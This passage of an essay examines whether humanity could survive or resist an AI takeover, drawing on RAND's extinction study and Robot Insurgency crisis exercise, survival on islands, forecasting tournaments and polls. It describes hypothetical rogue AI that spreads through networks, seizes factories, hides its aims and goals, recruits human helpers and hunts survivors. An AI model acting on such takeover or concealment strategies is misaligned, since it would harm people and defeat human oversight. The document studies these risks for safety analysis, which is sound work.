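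The 820,000 survivors would number about twenty times Smith's figure, so their genes probably wouldn't be the main problem. Where they lived would matter much more. If the attack left one person in 10,000 alive at random, London would have about 900 survivors, a town of 20,000 would have two, and most villages would have none. If the survivors were instead the entire population of a country slightly smaller than Fiji, with its farms, schools and families intact, they could have a harvest and a government the following year.

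Food might be less of a problem at first than it seems. If the world had three months of food in storage and the attack didn't destroy it, those stocks would feed one ten-thousandth of the population for 2,500 years. The food would rot long before then, so the survivors would have to farm within a few years, and farmers are easy to find from the air. If the population grew 1 percent a year, it would take more than 900 years to return to 8.2 billion.

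A population of 820,000 also could not run a modern industry, even if everyone were in one place. They could scavenge rifles, radios and batteries for a while, but would struggle to replace what they lost.

About 1 percent of Lithuanians were partisans at the height of their war against the Soviet Union. The same share of 820,000 survivors would be 8,200 fighters worldwide. If each one destroyed a machine every ten days, as in the earlier example, they would destroy about 25,000 a month. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. That number may be far too high, but even a fortieth of it would replace the losses.

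### Islands

Survivors would have a better chance of staying together on an island. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. In the part of Samoa that New Zealand ran, the authorities let an infected ship dock, and more than a fifth of the people died.

In a 2020 article in *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island nations as potential refuges from an extreme pandemic. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. They later studied nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Australia and New Zealand did well again, mostly because they grow far more food than their people eat. But New Zealand imports its fuel, so it could have trouble running tractors and transporting food.

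Quarantine protects an island from a virus because the virus can't cross the sea without a carrier. But an island has serious disadvantages against an enemy that is looking for people. Nearly all successful eradications of goats and rats have taken place on islands, because the animals there can't leave and new ones can't easily arrive. Australia is large enough to make a search slow, but an AI could find Iceland's towns on an old map. An island refuge is therefore most useful if the AI kills people with something that spreads by itself and then doesn't check for survivors.

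### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) considers checking for survivors as well as the attack itself. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

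The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and reached a different conclusion about each:

- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction. Even if it could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably live through the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, and could rebuild.
- **Engineered diseases:** They couldn't say whether extinction was likely, but they couldn't rule it out. The main difficulty for the AI would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.
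- **Climate change:** Ordinary global warming would not be enough. Deliberately making the planet too hot to live on could cause extinction, but it wasn't clear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling the last of these a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis. The report's findings are less reassuring than the hypothesis it started with, because one of the three routes could kill everyone and another might.

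Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. It would have to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it were dead. It would need to be self-sufficient in this way because it would still have to go after the remaining survivors once society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps even by accident.

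The requirement that AI aim for extinction is the least convincing of the four. It follows from the routes that the team chose, such as secretly overheating the planet, which an AI would have to do deliberately. But the expansion of an AI's industry, which Greenblatt considers the largest source of extinction risk, could cause extinction without that aim.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields. In the Observatory's view, RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than them. A commenter replies that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should start by naming a strategy that RAND missed. This is a fair challenge, but critics can only name methods that people have already thought of. Although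 a study like RAND's can show that a known danger is enough to kill everyone, it can't rule out unknown dangers that could.

Some of the technology is also becoming less hypothetical. The disease scenario depends on human helpers or widely available, capable robots. In another publication, RAND raises the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, so the AI would not have to build them.

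Survival also looks less likely if there is more than one attack. A second disaster that killed 99.99 percent of the 820,000 survivors would leave 82 people. It would probably kill a smaller share than the first, which would have spared mostly the isolated and the well prepared. But even if later disasters killed only 90 percent each, three of them would reduce 820,000 people to 820. RAND's report accepts that a capable enemy might combine several methods and that a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to later disasters, so the risk of extinction could be high even if the surviving population were viable.

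The Observatory's stronger point is that conquerors seldom take power by killing everyone. They kill enough people to make the rest give up, and an AI that controlled the world could kill the survivors later by any means it liked. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of nine million. The Netherlands then surrendered, although its army had already been fighting for several days and was losing.

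Most of the killing in the Netherlands came after the surrender. Over the next few years the occupiers deported and murdered about 102,000 of the country's Jews, nearly ninety times the number who died in the bombing. The Dutch resistance hid thousands of others and kept going for five years, but it couldn't stop the deportations. The occupation ended only when the Allied armies won.

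## Crisis exercises, forecasts, polls and audience experiments

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise that RAND held in 2025. The players act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, a massive cyberattack has hit the country's self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible, so the players have to guess.

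The players discuss what the president should do. The scenario then jumps forward a week, and they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and nobody knows what they want.

Each run took two hours. According to RAND's table of participants, 50 people played: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the last group to play was an official.

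The machines are the insurgents in this exercise, much as in Karnofsky's account of how an AI takeover might begin. The humans still have a government, an army and allies, and the exercise ends a week after the first attack. On Skynet's timeline in the Terminator story, that would be September 5, 1997, with about 32 years of war still to come. So the exercise is evidence about the start of a conflict with AI, but it can't show how a long resistance would go.

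### What the players lacked

The players most wanted to know who had attacked them. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. An AI that stayed anonymous for even a few weeks might lead its enemies to fight each other, as in Clymer's story.

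Players in every run also wanted to shut down the machines at risk, but they didn't know which ones those were or whether anyone could shut them down. Private companies build and run many of these systems, some of them abroad, so the government would need their help at very short notice. The players had no detailed list of which infrastructure to unplug first, no backups for finance, food and health care, and no good way to counterattack. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they were counting on to organize a response.

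They also wanted to understand the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it. The bargaining theory that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply to such wars assumes that each side can make an offer, but people would struggle to decide what to offer an enemy that won't communicate and whose goals they don't know.

The players came closest to discussing a popular resistance in two of the runs, when they considered what to tell the public. Some thought the danger might justify a kind of civil defense, in which ordinary people would destroy machines that could hurt them. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis, and the two groups did not settle the question. Resistance fighters would probably have the same argument, since their own families might rely on the pump or truck they wanted to smash.

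Many of the players, who included former deputy secretaries, thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so far, but RAND had written that spread into the scenario. The players recommended actions but did not play out the consequences, so the exercise had no winner or loser.

### What switching off the machines would do to people

Governments could try to stop a rogue AI by cutting off the computers, networks and electricity it runs on, but people depend on them too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply chain catastrophe, and that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. The figure of billions seems plausible only if life support includes water pumps and refrigerators. Even under a much narrower definition, many people would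 be at risk, since around three million people worldwide rely on dialysis and most of them would die within a few weeks without it.

In 2025, Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction and helped write up the exercise, also analyzed global technical options against a rogue AI, including shutting down the internet. Shops, banks and hospitals now order, pay and keep records online, so a shutdown would soon empty shop shelves even if the power stayed on.

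The damage would continue as long as the shutdown did. Gruetzemacher argues that people would have to get rid of the AI before restoring services, because otherwise it could come back when the services did. In the worst cases, he accepts catastrophic harm to people if it prevents something even worse. The commanders in *The Animatrix* make much the same choice when they blacken the sky, and they still lose.

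Officials who expected a shutdown to kill millions would hesitate, and the AI could use the delay. Partly for this reason, Gruetzemacher recommends securing food, medicines and backup power in advance, so that leaders know people can survive a shutdown.

Survivors of a takeover might find it easier to decide to attack a power station if the machines had already cut off their electricity, because the attack wouldn't cut power to their own hospitals. But they would have to reach the station first, and anyone the machines were keeping alive might also depend on it.

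### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead. Participants worked in teams, tried to persuade one another, and could earn money for good forecasts and arguments.

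The institute asked about catastrophe and extinction separately, which makes its results more useful here than those of most surveys. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and of the AI experts. The table adds the share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction, calculated as if each group's medians were one person's forecasts.

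| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters: AI catastrophe** | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| **Superforecasters: extinction from AI** | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| **Superforecasters: implied share** | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| **AI experts: AI catastrophe** | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| **AI experts: extinction from AI** | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| **AI experts: implied share** | 6% | 22% | 25% |

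The experts' forecasts to 2100 imply that an AI catastrophe would have a one in four chance of ending in extinction, while the superforecasters' imply a chance of a little over one in six. The groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen, which the experts considered nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did.

Nobody in the tournament forecast these shares directly, and dividing one median by another can mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2 and 10 percent, and the chance of extinction at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 percent, respectively. Dividing the median for extinction, 0.4 percent, by the median for catastrophe, 2 percent, suggests that 20 percent of catastrophes end in extinction. But the forecasters' individual shares are 90, 5 and 4 percent, with a median of 5 percent.

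The result also depends on which forecasters are counted. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute scored people's long-range forecasting by how well they predicted one another's answers. Among the 16 superforecasters who did this best, the median forecasts were 1.82 percent for catastrophe and 0.088 percent for extinction, which imply that only 5 percent of catastrophes would end in extinction.

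Even the experts' figure of 25 percent implies that some people would survive three out of four catastrophes. The figure covers only survival. Some of these catastrophes would involve no takeover, such as a nuclear war that AI helped to start, so the survivors would have no machine army to fight. Others might leave billions of people alive under guard. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover is also 25 percent, while Levin's figures imply nearly 80 percent.

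### Why the forecasters expected survivors

Most of those who doubted extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and around ten thousand live in uncontacted tribes, and that the tribes alone are twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate them because they don't threaten it.

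Like the comparison with city rats, this helps explain why people might survive, but fighters who blew up a substation wouldn't have that protection.

A different team did expect people to fight. It argued that some or all of the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan would try to stop an AI while it was still gaining control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories. Because this war would come before the machines had won, the argument gives some reason to expect that people could prevent a takeover, but none to think that they could reverse one after those armies had lost.

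AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies directly to the forecasters. It accepts that an AI might not bother to hunt down remote populations such as uncontacted tribes, but argues that industrial expansion would kill them after the takeover unless the AI cared about people at least a little. Industrial expansion is also the largest extinction risk in Greenblatt's notes.

The superforecasters did see a higher risk of human extinction over a longer period. In a survey after the tournament, assuming that AI able to replace all human labor arrived by 2070, their median estimate was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The experts' median rose only from 6 to 7 percent. The question didn't specify what would cause the extinction, so part of the superforecasters' increase may have nothing to do with machines.

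### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. These figures come from the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, where a reader also points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who finished may have been those most willing to spend months thinking about existential risks.

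Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the experts and superforecasters on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. This was a fair test of short-range forecasting, but it could not show which group is right about extinction by 2100.

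In a separate survey of the public, people's estimates of the chance of human extinction were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when it asked for percentages. A drop of that size would turn 5 percent into one in 20 million. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking in probabilities. Readers of public polls on extinction still have reason to check whether the pollster asked for odds or percentages.

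### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if it progressed rapidly enough to match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. If AI instead remained a capable assistant, the figure was 2 percent.

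The panel uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The expert figure for rapid progress is close to the unconditional 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022, but the people and the question are different, so the similarity is poor evidence that opinion has stayed the same. These figures don't separate catastrophes that leave survivors from those that end in extinction.

The panel also considered much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, while the public put it at 35 percent. The death toll in RAND's fictional attack on Los Angeles would be too low to qualify, though the damage might be enough. Some forecasters expected such disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

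Other surveys combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so they are nearly useless for this question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer for the combined outcome was 5 percent. Researchers who were asked about people failing to control advanced AI gave a median of 10 percent, although that version is narrower and should have received a lower probability.

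In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In both surveys, someone who expected a plague to kill everyone in a day could have given the same answer as someone who expected a hopeless thousand-year rebellion.

### Polls about a hostile AI

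A blogger who writes about AI asked more directly about a fight in a series of Twitter polls in 2023. The polls described a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead. It could copy itself and use existing technology, but it couldn't make itself smarter or invent anything fundamentally new. Its ten-step plan began with making money and hiring people and ended with killing everyone. At each step, voters were supposed to assume that the earlier ones had worked.

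Voters were most doubtful about the step in which the AI stops anyone from creating a rival superintelligence. About 49 percent thought it would probably fail, and 44 percent thought it would probably succeed. Even at the last step, when the AI controls the world and has automated all the infrastructure it needs, about a third of voters thought it would probably fail to kill everyone.

Thirty-four percent of voters thought the AI's plan as a whole would probably succeed, 49 percent thought it wouldn't, and the rest only wanted to see the results. The answers about the whole plan don't fit well with those about its steps. If each of the ten steps had an 80 percent chance of working given the earlier ones, the plan would have only an 11 percent chance, so people who thought every step would "probably" work needed to be very sure of most of them to back the plan. Largely the same 30 percent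 of voters seem to have rejected each of the last five steps, probably because they were voting on whether machines could ever beat people rather than on the particular question.

Anyone on Twitter could vote, and most of the voters presumably already followed arguments about AI. The blogger worried afterward that limiting the AI to ordinary tools had led people to see the contest as an underdog story, in which John Connor might still bring down Skynet. If so, the polls partly measured the good-story bias that Bostrom describes.

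*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025, had far fewer respondents. Twenty-one people picked, from a range of outcomes, the mildest one they would still call doom. About 80 percent of them didn't count losing control to AI as doom if people otherwise did well. Only 12 people estimated the chance that AI would cause mass deaths, and their median estimate was 15 percent. The median estimate for the chance that humans would lose control without mass deaths was also 15 percent. Some other questions had as few as five responses. Most respondents were forum readers, and a few probably came from LessWrong.

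The list of outcomes is more informative than the votes. None of the eleven has people fighting back. They include a thousand people living in a space station forever, a thousand in a bunker who later repopulate the Earth, and an AI that freezes humanity and thaws it out when the planet has cooled. One commenter objected that most of the milder outcomes wouldn't last, because people who are powerless, worthless and in the way "just end up dead."

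YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a much better sample but a different question. YouGov polled 1,128 American adults in August 2025, weighted to represent the country, and let them pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Sixteen percent picked robots or AI, behind nuclear war (55 percent), climate change (34), a pandemic (26) and an asteroid (22). The share picking robots or AI was 21 percent among people under 30 and 11 percent among those 65 and over.

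Respondents who picked AI ranked it among the more likely causes of human extinction, but they didn't necessarily expect extinction. The question also doesn't cover who would win a war with machines. People who didn't pick AI might think that humanity would defeat it, that it would keep people alive under its control, or that it will never be dangerous.

### Do films change what people believe?

At least one forecaster in the 2022 tournament thought films could influence armies. Hadshar quotes one team's reasoning that the risk of AI leading to nuclear war is growing partly because non-Western militaries may not have "taken to heart movies like Terminator and Wargames." The argument is strange because people outside the West have watched *The Terminator* too, but it shows that even careful forecasters can treat the films as evidence.

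In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans on their views of fully autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots, and asked which frightening films with armed AI they had seen. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter also reminded some respondents of science fiction before asking about the weapons. The reminder seems to have mainly affected people who already watched a lot of science fiction, which the researchers call the "sci-fi geek effect."

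Watching these films may make people oppose armed robots, or people who already distrust armed robots may enjoy films with robot villains. The reminder is better evidence because the researchers decided who got it, but it tested the effect of thinking about films rather than watching them. Opposing a weapon also doesn't show whether someone believes people could defeat it. Someone might leave *The Terminator* wanting a ban on killer robots and still feel sure that humanity would win in the end.

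A survey about another disaster film, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), has a similar limit. In the film, climate change brings on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz found that Americans who had seen it were more worried about climate change than those who hadn't, even though its science is unrealistic. But viewers had chosen to see the film, so they may already have been more worried, and the survey asked about the danger rather than what survivors could do afterward.

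A fairly simple experiment could test whether films make people believe in a successful resistance. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a film in which humanity wins after losing the world, one in which it stays beaten, or one without AI. They would then ask separately whether anyone would survive a real takeover, whether the survivors could fight, and whether they could win. If 20 percent of the people who saw the film without AI believed in an eventual human victory, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 30 percent. They should also ask again a month later, because a belief that fades by then would matter much less than a lasting one.
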